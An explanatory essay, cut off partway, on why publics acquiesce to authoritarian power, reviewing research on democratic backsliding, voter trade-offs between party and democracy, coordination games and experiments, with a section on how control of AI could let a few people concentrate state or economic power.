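# Why publics accept authoritarian power, and whether they would accept it when AI makes it possible

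## What public acquiescence is and why it matters

In politics, acquiescence means not resisting a transfer of power, whether people cheer for it or merely let it happen. The power may go to a general, an elected president or the owner of a company. Political scientists study acquiescence because most rulers depend on the cooperation of taxpayers, clerks and police, and because most leaders who have broken democracies this century first won an election.

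People acquiesce for four reasons. Some approve. In 2007 Ecuador's new president, Rafael Correa, asked voters whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent said yes (Bermeo 2016, *On Democratic Backsliding*). The assembly then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. Other people are indifferent. When Brazilian officers deposed Emperor Pedro II in November 1889, the journalist Aristides Lobo, himself a republican, wrote that the people had looked on in bewilderment and that many took the troops for a parade. Fear is the most familiar reason. After the coup of September 1973, Chile's junta held thousands of prisoners in Santiago's National Stadium, and its opponents had good cause to keep quiet. Resignation, the belief that resistance is useless, is harder to see. Czechs and Slovaks protested against the Soviet-led invasion of August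 1968, but within a few years most had retreated into work and family because the foreign troops were still there and showed no sign of leaving.

Real cases mix the four (there was plenty of fear in Prague too), and they look much the same from outside because the streets are quiet in all of them. Polls cannot reliably distinguish them, since people may practise preference falsification, which means stating in public a political preference that differs from the one they hold in private. List experiments partly correct for this by asking people only how many items on a list they agree with, so that no one reveals a view on the sensitive item. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, cites list experiments that Timothy Frye and his collaborators ran in Russia in early 2015. They put support for Vladimir Putin at around 80 percent, roughly ten points lower than ordinary surveys did.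 These results suggest that caution inflated Putin's ratings somewhat, but that most of the support was real.

### From coups to elected leaders

Checks and balances are the courts, legislatures, auditors and other bodies that can stop or punish a leader. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of those checks, of elections or of civil liberties, usually by elected officials. Bermeo uses the term more broadly, for any state-led weakening or removal, sudden or gradual, of the institutions that sustain a democracy, and divides it into six forms.

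| Form | What happens | Trend as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Coup d'état | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the sitting executive | Well below the level of the 1960s |
| Executive coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution at one stroke | Five in the 1990s; one, in Niger, from 2000 to 2013 |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government and promise new elections soon | 85 percent of successful coups after 1990, 35 percent before |
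| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader removes limits on the leader's own office one by one, often by legal steps | Increasing |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents tilt the contest long before polling day | Increasing |

Executive aggrandizement matters most here. Bermeo says its defining feature is that every change is approved by a vote or made by a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it. Turkey is her main example. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, which among other things let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Some of these measures also reduced the power of military and civilian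 elites with poor democratic credentials, which made the measures easier to defend as reform.

Bermeo argues that this displaced the coup because ambitious politicians respond to incentives. Foreign donors began to cut off aid after illegal seizures of power, and election monitors made crude fraud riskier, so leaders moved to methods that were harder for outsiders to condemn. Leaders also had domestic reasons. All three of Correa's elected predecessors had lost office early, so he had an obvious interest in weakening the institutions that had helped remove them.

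Svolik examined 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. Elected incumbents caused 88 of these downgrades by subverting democracy, and military coups caused 46. Since the 2000s, incumbents have been responsible for four out of five democratic breakdowns.

Bermeo was fairly hopeful at the end of 2015. She thought the newer forms of backsliding were milder than the old ones and easier to reverse. The numbers since then look worse. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the latest survey from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Those 44 hold 41 percent of the world's population. The institute has thousands of scholars and other experts rate countries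 on hundreds of attributes of democracy. It counts a country as becoming more autocratic when small yearly falls on an index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. The total includes dictatorships that are growing harsher as well as democracies in decline. It rests on expert judgment, and political scientists still argue about how large the worldwide decline is. The figure for 2025 may still rise, because the method is cautious about recent years. The United States is among the 44 countries, and its rating for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025 alone, while its ratings for elections held steady.

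### Why the public can be a check at all

Unlike a general, who needs soldiers to seize power, an elected leader needs votes, first to take office and then, in most cases, to control a legislature that will pass the necessary laws. This usually takes several elections, so voters get repeated chances to stop it. Svolik points out that Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms before Freedom House downgraded the country in 2019, and that critics there had been loudly describing what he was doing. Voters who let such things happen still expressed support for democracy. Through the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was dismantling Venezuela's institutions, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with statements such as "democracy is the best system of government."

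Resisting a ruler is difficult partly because no citizen can do much alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler who wrongs one group stays in power if the other groups do not react, so each group's willingness to resist depends on what it expects the others to do.

A small game between a ruler and two groups, A and B, makes this precise. The main payoffs come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which adapted Weingast's model for the laboratory. When the ruler successfully wrongs a group, for example by seizing its property, the group loses 6, the ruler gains 3, and the other 3 is wasted. The attack fails only if both groups resist. To complete the example, suppose that each group starts with 8 and the ruler with 6, that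 a group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works, and that a ruler whose attack fails ends with 0.

Suppose the ruler attacks both groups at once. If both resist, each keeps 7, and if neither does, each is left with 2. A group that resists alone ends with 1. Each group therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so whether both resist or neither does depends only on what they expect of each other.

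A cleverer ruler attacks A alone and hands B one of the 3 units:

| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 7, B 7, ruler 0 | A 1, B 9, ruler 8 |
| A stays quiet | A 2, B 8, ruler 8 | A 2, B 9, ruler 8 |

B does better by staying quiet whatever A does. A can predict this, and resisting alone would leave A with 1 instead of 2, so A stays quiet too. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6.

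In Weingast's solution, the game is repeated, and each group resists any attack, on itself or on the other, as long as the other has always done the same. A single lapse ends the arrangement, and the ruler then attacks both groups in every round. If the ruler attacks A, B gets 9 today and 2 in each later round if it acquiesces, or 7 today and 8 in each later round if it resists. By resisting, B gives up 2 today and gains 6 in each later round. If δ is the weight that B gives to the next round relative to the present one, resisting is better for B when 6δ/(1 − δ) > 2, or δ > 1/4. A ruler who foresees this resistance leaves both groups alone. Weingast calls such limits on the ruler self-enforcing, because officials keep to them out of self-interest.

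All of this requires A and B to agree on what counts as an attack, and each to know that the other agrees. If A regards a purge of judges as an assault on everyone's rights and B regards it as overdue reform, B will not resist. A, expecting this, will not resist either, and the ruler can proceed. A written constitution can supply the shared understanding that citizens need. Executive aggrandizement erodes it, because each step is legal and few steps stand out as the decisive violation. Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) and concluded that small, incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. Bermeo adds that changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries are often too arcane to provoke protests, and that a leader can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests.

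The model probably overstates how much repeated play helps subordinates resist. Cason and Mui noticed that repetition also lets the ruler retaliate against any beneficiary who sides with the current victim, by making that beneficiary a victim too. They tested this with 378 participants, most of them playing repeatedly in the same groups of three. Leaders soon learned not to attack both subordinates at once, but they still chose divide-and-conquer at least half the time. In one version, only the favoured player resisted in the opening round of nine games, and in eight of those games the leader attacked that player next. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted significantly more often.

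Talking also helped. In an earlier experiment without fixed groups, Cason and Mui found that letting subordinates exchange non-binding messages raised the share of rounds with no attack from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on the kind of message. Students playing for modest sums are in a very different position from citizens facing a police force, though Cason and Mui later found the same rates of attack and resistance when small groups replaced individuals. It seems important that the leader could not read the messages in the repeated games. A ruler who can see who resisted and what the others are saying to each other removes the two conditions that helped most.

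### When the power rests on AI

AI-enabled concentration of power means that a few people use their control of AI systems to gain lasting control over a state, an economy or both. Control is lasting if ordinary elections, courts or competitors can no longer undo it. In a state, a leader or a small circle would use AI for work such as policing, administration or propaganda to escape the checks on their office. In a company, owners or managers would control systems that other firms and the government cannot do without, so they could set terms that nobody could refuse. Acquiescence differs between the two, because citizens can vote against a president but mostly accept a company's power by using its products, working with them and not pressing legislators to intervene.

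*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes the means that governments and companies already have to misuse the methods that make AI models behave as intended. Governments can write the rules and forbid the alternatives. Chinese measures from 2023, for example, require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". The companies that train the models have more direct control, because they choose the data and the instructions. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model Grok, and its tone soon shifted. These examples involve control over information, which is well short of lasting control over a state or an economy.

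As of early October 2026, a few American companies control the strongest AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis's capability index (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, September 2026), and OpenAI and Google are the other main contenders. The companies largely decide who may use which capabilities. OpenAI, for example, restricts the full hacking abilities of its flagship model to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that is voluntary and that no court can enforce (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). Under the accord, which an Associated Press headline (September 2026) called an agreement to "self-police", the companies are to have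 internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). New York has a binding law for developers of frontier models, the RAISE Act, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

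Scholars offer six views that bear on whether a public would go along with such a concentration of power. The first is that voters value democracy but trade it for party and policy. The evidence for this comes largely from candidate-choice experiments, which are surveys in which people choose between invented candidates whose traits the researchers assign at random. The second is that voters give up checks on power to protect themselves, either from a rich elite or from opponents who they believe will attack democracy first. The fear of opponents is known as the subversion dilemma. The third comes from psychologists who study the authoritarian predisposition, a lasting personal tendency to value obedience and sameness over individual freedom. They argue that upheaval turns this tendency into a demand for strong authority. The fourth, from scholars of modern dictatorship, is that rulers manufacture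 consent or silence. These scholars describe an "informational autocracy", in which the leader rules mainly by convincing people of his or her competence and less by open terror. The fifth view, which opposes the first four, is that elites decide and the public follows. The sixth and newest is that AI will make public consent unnecessary, because machines can do the work of the people who might have refused.

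Four questions about AI and public opinion remain in dispute. The first is whether people actually want unchecked leaders, or government by AI. The second is whether they come to accept surveillance once it is in use. Researchers can sometimes test this with a natural experiment, which uses an accident of history or law to compare similar groups, only some of which were exposed to a cause. The third is whether AI can persuade a public to accept concentrated power. The fourth is why people accept the power of companies they say they distrust.

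## The view that voters trade democracy for party and policy

Svolik thinks that most of the Venezuelans who praised democracy in surveys while re-electing Hugo Chávez meant what they said. In his account, voters value democracy, but they also care about taxes, immigration, religion and which party governs, and they have to weigh all of these in a single vote. Chávez promised redistribution but showed growing contempt for checks on his power. His opponents claimed to be more democratic, but his supporters disliked their economic policies. When the two sides of a country want very different things, voting against one's own side means accepting policies one strongly dislikes, and Svolik argues that most people will not do that to protect democracy.

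Svolik also finds the pattern in older data. In March 1966 the polling firm Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad to ban the Peronists, a popular movement that favoured workers and redistribution, from future elections. The best-educated Argentines objected least, even though educated people usually express the strongest support for democracy, in Argentina as elsewhere. But they were also better off, and a Peronist government threatened their incomes. Three months later the army took power to suppress the left. One correlation in one survey proves little about motives, though, and Svolik has since relied mostly on experiments.

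### Putting a price on democracy

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, wrote the idea down as a formula for how much voter i likes candidate j:

uᵢⱼ = −Σₖ αₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − δMⱼ

The sum runs over the policy issues, numbered k. On each issue, xᵢₖ is the policy the voter likes best, xⱼₖ is the policy the candidate offers, and αₖ is how much the issue matters to the voter. Because the gap between the two policies is squared, doubling it quadruples the voter's loss on that issue. Mⱼ, for "manipulation", measures how undemocratic the candidate's position is. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the candidate violates a democratic principle and 0 otherwise. The weight voters put on fair democratic competition is δ, which is unrelated to the δ in the resistance game of the previous section. Voters in this model differ only in what they want from policy, and none of them likes manipulation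 for its own sake.

Now take a single issue and two candidates, with candidate 1 to the right of candidate 2, so that x₁ > x₂. If both respect democracy, the swing voter, who is indifferent between them, sits at the midpoint of their platforms. If one of them violates a principle, the swing voter sits at

(x₁ + x₂)/2 ± δ/(2α(x₁ − x₂))

with a plus if candidate 1 is the violator and a minus if candidate 2 is. The people between the midpoint and the new swing voter are the ones who defect. They prefer the violator's policies but vote for the rival.

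Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, with voters spread evenly along it, and that δ = 8 and α = 1. Candidate 1 stands at 7 and candidate 2 at 3. If candidate 1 violates a principle, the swing voter's position shifts by 8/(2 × 4) = 1 point, from 5 to 6. The 10 percent of voters between those points defect, and candidate 1 falls from 50 percent of the vote to 40. If the platforms are instead at 9 and 1, the midpoint is still 5, but the swing voter's position shifts by only 8/(2 × 8) = 0.5 points, and 5 percent defect.

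When the platforms are 7 and 3, a voter at 5.8 prefers candidate 1's policy by 2.8² − 1.2² = 6.4. This is less than the 8 she deducts for the violation, so she defects. When the platforms are 9 and 1, she prefers his policy by 4.8² − 3.2² = 12.8, so she stays with him. She cares about democracy equally in both races, but the alternative is worse in the second.

Polarization can also take the form of voters who care more intensely about policy (a higher α) or who cluster at the extremes. Either change halves the punishment in this example:

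| Platforms | α | Voters | Swing voter moves by | Share who defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 1 | Spread evenly | 1 point | 10% |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | Spread evenly | 0.5 point | 5% |
| 7 and 3 | 2 | Spread evenly | 0.5 point | 5% |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 80% below 3 or above 7, the rest spread evenly between | 1 point | 5% |

The effect can compound when voters care about several issues. If the people who want low taxes also want little immigration, the candidate who suits them on one issue suits them on the other, and they have twice the reason to stay. When a voter prefers one candidate on taxes and the other on immigration, the two preferences partly cancel out, and the voter loses less by switching.

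Whether defections deter a leader depends on how far ahead the leader is. If both platforms shift one point to the left, to 6 and 2, candidate 1 starts with 60 percent of the vote. A violation cuts that to 50 percent, so the candidate risks losing. If the platforms are farther apart, at 8 and 0, the candidate also starts with 60 percent but drops only to 55, and can violate the principle and still win comfortably.

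### What Americans chose

Graham and Svolik tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, 11 of them in the main design. The researchers randomised the candidates' age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and policies. In seven of the 11 choices, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of the candidate's own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The opponent had a harmless detail in their profile instead, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In the other four, both candidates had harmless details, as a baseline.

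The descriptions of the positions avoided loaded terms such as "voter suppression", so respondents had to judge the positions for themselves. Most were able to do this, as the vast majority had rated the same practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier.

Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3, a loss of 11.7 points and enough to defeat almost anyone in a close race. But that average includes many match-ups that voters rarely see, such as a Democrat running to the right of a Republican. When Graham and Svolik kept only the contests between a Democrat and a Republican with different platforms, in which the Republican was further right on both issues, the loss fell to 3.5 points. Since each defector also adds a vote to the other side, a loss of that size can overturn a lead of about 7 points. Only 5.1 percent of US House districts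 were that close in 2016, and 15.2 percent in 2018.

When neither candidate did anything undemocratic, 63.1 percent of respondents voted for their own party. When their own candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent still did, so the party lost only 13.1 percent of its voters. Independents who leaned towards a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat its undemocratic candidate, whereas most strong partisans stayed. Svolik points out that, by the usual survey measures, moderates seem to care about democracy no more than strong partisans do. The likelier explanation is that they give up less by leaving.

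Supporters of both parties also applied a double standard, and to about the same degree: they were harder on violations by the other side. This appeared even in contests between two candidates of the same party. When both candidates were Republicans, for example, Republican voters were more forgiving of violations than Democrats were. That is hard to explain with the simple version of the model, because a Republican gives up nothing in party terms by picking the more democratic of two Republicans. The double standard also limits what primaries can do, because in most states the voters who would punish a candidate most severely may not take part in that candidate's primary.

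Graham and Svolik therefore added a term for partisan bias, π, which reduces the weight on a violation from δ to δ(1 − π) when the violator belongs to the voter's own party. A π of 0 would mean that voters are fully principled, and a π of 1 that they object only to the other party's violations. They estimated π at 0.484, about halfway between the two. In the worked example, this lowers the penalty for the violation from 8 to roughly 4. If the voters between 5 and 6 belong to candidate 1's party, only about 5 percent of the electorate defects instead of 10, even when the platforms are 7 and 3.

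Other researchers have found the same double standard in attitudes to policy. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes an experiment in which respondents were more willing to support measures that erode democratic norms when their own party held power in the scenario. In a candidate-choice experiment by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, Democrats and Republicans were each about 19 points more likely to pick a candidate from their own party. That effect was larger than that of any policy or democratic principle in the experiment, according to the University of Rochester, where one of the group's members works.

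The type of violation also mattered in Graham and Svolik's data. Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, and those who wanted to ignore court rulings lost 14.1. Executive aggrandizement was among the violations that respondents punished least. Candidates who suggested that the governor rule by executive order lost 10.5 points, compared with 10.6 for gerrymandering (drawing district boundaries to favour a party) and 10.2 for a ban on protests. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and a conviction for underpaying taxes more severely than any of the undemocratic positions. However, all the violations were mild by design, and an openly dictatorial candidate might have done much worse.

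Polarized voters in other countries behave similarly. Svolik and his collaborators ran similar experiments in Turkey and Venezuela, where candidates lost up to 35 percent of the vote for some violations, but the penalty again shrank as the differences in policy or party grew. In 2016 Svolik offered Venezuelans a choice between a leftist who would keep the heavily biased electoral commission and a rightist who would appoint an independent one. A narrow majority chose the rightist, but most people on the left did not.

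### An assault in Montana

All of this evidence involves invented candidates, but Graham and Svolik also studied a real election in Montana. The day before the May 2017 special election for the state's only US House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a *Guardian* reporter who had pressed him about health care. The attack dominated the news that evening, and by morning the state's three major newspapers had withdrawn their endorsements of Gianforte. By then election officials had already received 92.5 percent of the absentee ballots. Most voters had therefore cast their ballots without knowing about the assault, while those who voted on election day could react to it.

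Graham and Svolik compared election-day voters with absentee voters in 87 precincts. They calculated the change in the Republican vote share since November 2016 for each group, then subtracted the absentee change from the election-day change. The difference was a Republican loss of 3.6 points, which is the effect of the assault if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The loss was concentrated in politically moderate precincts and shrank the more Republican the precinct was.

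Gianforte won by 50.2 percent to 44.1 percent. Absentee voters cast about 73 percent of the ballots, so the assault probably lost him around one point overall. If absentee voters had known about it and reacted as election-day voters did, he would probably still have won, though narrowly.

The evidence is more limited than it appears. Only nine of the 87 precincts had voted less than half Republican in 2016, so there is little evidence of how Democratic areas reacted. Graham and Svolik had older results for 68 precincts and could confirm in 41 of them that the two groups had previously moved roughly in parallel. Voters may also have seen the assault as a display of bad temper rather than an attack on press freedom. Still, the real-world penalty of 3.6 points is close to the 3.5 points from the survey's most realistic match-ups. Some of that similarity is surely coincidence, since the two figures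 come from different offences and different voters, but both are far below 11.7.

### Do voters know what they are giving up?

In the basic model, every voter sees the same violation, M, and gives democracy the same weight, δ. Later researchers have questioned both assumptions, and their alternatives would change the possible remedies.

Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many people never face this trade because they do not see their own side's violations as violations. People are uncomfortable believing both that they are democrats and that their preferred politician is acting undemocratically, and the easiest way to resolve this is to change their minds about what is democratic. He describes two ways they may do so. In what he calls democratic transmission, they ignore the conduct and judge the policy, so a politician who restricts immigration undemocratically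 gets credit for restricting immigration. In what he calls democratic elevation, they stop asking whether a politician followed the rules and ask whether the result is good for the country, on the theory that what is good for the country must be good for democracy.

Krishnarajan gave about 3,300 Americans descriptions of politicians' behaviour and asked how democratic it was. The descriptions varied at random in whether the behaviour broke democratic rules and whether it served the left or the right. Right-wing respondents rated ordinary right-wing behaviour as much more democratic than identical left-wing behaviour. They even rated undemocratic right-wing behaviour as equally or more democratic than left-wing behaviour that broke no rules. Left-wing respondents showed the opposite bias just as strongly. When respondents explained their answers in their own words, Krishnarajan found signs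 of both transmission and elevation. He repeated the core of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the bias in all kinds of political systems. It was weaker in old, well-functioning democracies and more widespread in countries that had recently backslid. This could be because people who rationalize let leaders break more rules, or because people learn to rationalize when leaders break rules and go unpunished.

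This seems to contradict Graham and Svolik, whose respondents had correctly identified the undemocratic practices in advance. But those respondents rated the practices in a list, with no candidate to defend. Someone can know that governors should obey the courts and still find a reason to excuse this governor, facing these judges. When Graham and Svolik re-estimated their model with each person's own earlier rating in place of M, the results barely changed, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation. That does not rule out rationalization at the moment of choice, and their partisan discount of 48 percent would be expected with or without it. Krishnarajan's evidence is also limited, because some of the violations he tested were subtle, such as restricting senators' campaigning near hospitals, and people may be readier to excuse those than a stolen election.

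If voters deliberately trade democracy for party or policy, lower political stakes or a more acceptable alternative candidate should persuade some of them to stop. Those changes may help less if voters rationalize, because they do not believe they are giving anything up. Rationalization also makes the coordination problem in Weingast's game harder, because citizens must agree on what counts as an attack on democracy, and Krishnarajan's respondents disagreed about this along party lines.

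Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025), in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, question the assumption that everyone gives liberal democracy the same weight. They studied Poland, where the Law and Justice party had brought the public media under government control and remodelled the courts from 2015 on. They distinguish three ideas of democracy. Liberals want limits on the government and equal rights for everyone. Majoritarians think whatever the majority supports is democratic, including measures that weaken minorities or courts. People with an authoritarian idea of democracy judge a system mainly by whether it keeps order.

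In the summer of 2021 they asked a sample of Poles how essential various features were to democracy, then had them choose between pairs of invented parliamentary candidates. The final sample was 1,979 people, who each made 12 choices and rated all 24 candidates on a seven-point scale. The candidates differed in age, gender, party, policies and their views on judges and public media. A candidate might want judges to be selected by cross-party consensus (the liberal option), by the government or by the leader of the ruling party. A candidate might also want public media to report independently, to justify government policy to the public or to defend the government against criticism.

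Each person gave twenty-four ratings, which is enough to estimate roughly how much that individual cares about these views, whereas most such experiments yield only an average. Wunsch and colleagues found that people with a more liberal idea of democracy punished candidates with non-liberal views more harshly, including candidates of their own party. This held after the researchers controlled for party preference and social background.

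Some of what looks like a trade in Svolik's model may be people getting the kind of democracy they wanted. A majoritarian who votes for a candidate who wants the government to pick judges has not necessarily sacrificed anything. But Wunsch and colleagues could not assign ideas of democracy at random, and people may have picked theirs up from the parties they support. Sharing a party with a candidate also had the largest average effect on choices in their data, larger than anything the candidate said about judges or media. The results fit a version of the model in which people differ in δ, the weight they put on democracy, and a leader can do well by finding those for whom it is low.

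Leaders who want to weaken democracy usually claim to be saving it, and such claims might work well if people are inclined to rationalize. Bor and Mazepus (2026) tested this on 5,008 people in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*. In early November 2024, just before the presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a short mock news story about a state law that let an official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The researchers varied which party had passed the law and what its spokesperson said. Some readers were given no justification, some read that the party's majority gave it a mandate, and some read that the law would stop the other party from committing fraud. In every version, opponents and a non-partisan organization criticized the law.

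On a scale from 0 to 1, people supported the law 0.10 more when their own party had passed it. The justifications made no measurable difference. One reason is that many people were not paying close attention. Afterwards, only 56 percent could say which party had passed the law, and only 59 percent could say what reason it had given. Among those who had read carefully, the justifications raised support by 0.05 or 0.06, but the effect of party rose to 0.27.

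In the Polish half of the study, which described a plan to take control of public television, Bor and Mazepus made respondents who had missed these details read the story again. The plan came from either the respondent's favourite or least favourite party, and support for it was 0.20 higher when it came from the favourite. The claim of a mandate had no clear effect overall, and the claim of a threat from the other party raised support by 0.04. Both claims raised support slightly among the party's own supporters (by 0.06 and 0.08) and had no effect on its opponents.

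Excuses may work better elsewhere. Bor and Mazepus cite experiments in Britain and Spain in which appeals to the majority won support for expanding executive power. The constant criticism in their stories may also have made the excuses less effective, since *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies* (Hobolt and Osnabrügge, 2024) found that how other politicians react to authoritarian behaviour affects how people vote. But the simplest reading is that voters respond mostly to the party label, and that those who want to excuse their own side can do so without hearing a justification. The claim that the other party is the real threat, which appeals to the fear behind the subversion dilemma, worked slightly better in Poland.

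### Are voters better than this?

Votes are a crude measure of disapproval, because people can be appalled by their own party's candidate and still vote for that candidate if they think the opponent is worse. In three survey experiments with 8,800 Americans, one political scientist therefore also measured how people felt about the parties. The first experiment described clear wrongdoing by the respondent's own party, namely ballot fraud and misinformation. The second used gerrymandering, whose legality is less clear, and the third attributed a story about gerrymandering to either Fox News or MSNBC.

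As in earlier work, few people switched their vote, even when it was clear what their party had done. But people felt less attached to their party in all three experiments, and after the most blatant violations they also disliked the other party less. In the third experiment, people tended to discount the story when it came from the channel that favours the other side, although the difference was small. There is also some evidence of weaker party attachment outside surveys. Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen (2023) found that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Republicans on Twitter became less likely to describe themselves as Republicans, and that the change lasted.

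In Svolik's terms, a voter who feels less attached to a party gives up less by leaving it at the next election. That gives some grounds for hope, but the survey experiments did not follow people to a later election, and weaker attachment among voters may not deter a leader who needs one more term to capture the courts.

The design of the ballot may matter more. Most candidate-choice experiments offer a single race, so voters who punish an undemocratic candidate cannot support their party in another race. Real American ballots usually include several offices. Huang, Lovett and Helmke, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, varied the number of races and found that the punishment for antidemocratic candidates rose from 11 percent with one race to 17.9 percent with several. They call this democratic balancing. The effect was similar across different violations and combinations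 of offices, and results from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with it. An earlier conference paper, *Ticket splitting to support democracy*, suggests that part of the reason is moral licensing, in which people who have voted for one good cause feel freer to indulge themselves elsewhere on the ballot.

This is the best evidence that the original experiments were too pessimistic, and it fits the theory, because voters who can split their ticket give up less to defend democracy. However, the effect may be smaller in realistic contests. The starting point of 11 percent is close to Graham and Svolik's figure for all match-ups, and they found only 3.5 percent in realistic ones. A Senate seat also makes up for little of the loss of a presidency, so balancing should work best where it matters least, against undemocratic candidates for minor offices.

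Voters can also punish a party for undermining democracy without switching sides. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) distinguishes vote switching from backlash, in which people who would have stayed at home vote against the offending party, and from disengagement, in which that party's own supporters abstain. Surveys that force people to pick one of two candidates can miss backlash and disengagement. One of his cases is Istanbul, where the opposition's Ekrem İmamoğlu won the mayoral election in March 2019 by fewer than 14,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result after complaints from Erdoğan's party, and İmamoğlu won the rerun in June by about 800,000. Istanbul may not be typical, because few violations are as easy to understand as cancelling an election that one has just lost, and İmamoğlu's voters already had a candidate they liked.

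Survey experiments may also err in the opposite direction and make voters look more principled than they are. Trevor Incerti's *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) pools experiments on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In surveys, corruption lowered candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where researchers gave voters information about real politicians before elections, it had almost no effect. Incerti suggests that some survey respondents give the answer that sounds respectable, that researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and that real elections are more complicated than a survey's choice between two candidates.

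Corruption is a different offence, and voters in field experiments may never have read the leaflet or may have known about the corruption already. But it would be strange if the same problem did not affect surveys about democracy, where the respectable answer is at least as obvious. The comparison between one race and several should survive this better than the size of either penalty, because respondents in both groups had the same reason to look good. The 11.7 points are best treated as a ceiling for ordinary, legal-looking violations in a two-candidate race. Montana suggests that the true figure can be above zero, at least when the offence is vivid and everyone hears about it. Kristian Frederiksen, in *Do Partisanship and Policy Agreement Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (2024), also found that voters do punish undemocratic candidates but that party and policy weigh more.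 The ranking of motives is on firmer ground than any of the numbers. (Larry Bartels, who thinks that elites decide these matters, would doubt that either tells us much about why democracies fail.)

### If one party's leader gains AI-based powers

None of these experiments covered AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose an elected president begins to run police, tax and welfare agencies through AI systems that answer to the president's office, and each step is legal. On this view, most of the president's supporters would object in principle but vote for the president anyway, and the more they disliked the opposition, the fewer would defect. The change would look more like rule by executive order than like the prosecution of journalists, so the loss of votes would probably be at the low end, perhaps a few points in a polarized two-party race. Opponents would be alarmed, and many people on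 both sides would swap positions if the other party took over the same systems. The president should lose more votes if the systems were visibly used against reporters or courts, or if moderate supporters could tolerate the opponent. All this assumes the next election can still remove the president. If the systems have made that impossible by the time people are angry enough to defect, their defection will not matter. The view is less useful for companies, because customers and workers cannot vote an AI company's owners out of office.

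## The view that voters give up checks to protect themselves

Svolik argues that voters value checks on power but sometimes sacrifice them for other things they want. Other scholars think voters can have good reason to see the checks themselves as a threat, because a rich elite, a hostile party or a criminal gang may benefit more from them than ordinary people do. On this view, such voters choose an unchecked leader to protect themselves.

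### Protection from the rich

James Madison argued in 1788 that elections alone could not control politicians and that a constitution also needed "auxiliary precautions." Most economic models of the separation of powers support his view, because checks stop leaders from enriching themselves at voters' expense. Yet 72 percent of Venezuelan voters in 1999, 64 percent of Ecuadorians in 2008 and 61 percent of Bolivians in 2009 approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) suggest that voters do this because checks limit what politicians can take from office, which makes them cheap to bribe.

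The model has a poor majority and a rich minority. Citizens first vote on whether the constitution will include checks. They then elect a president and a legislator, and the poor majority chooses poor candidates for both offices. After the election, with probability q, the rich organize and can offer bribes in return for policy. The president then sets the tax rate and divides the revenue among the poor, the rich and himself. If there are checks, the legislator can reallocate the money the politicians were going to keep, but cannot change taxes or transfers.

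The president cares about money and about his own group. His utility is

V = a·v(m) + (1 − a)·U

where m is the money he takes from office plus any bribes, U is the income of a typical poor person, and a lies between 0 and 1. The function v rises more and more slowly, so his first million means more to him than his tenth.

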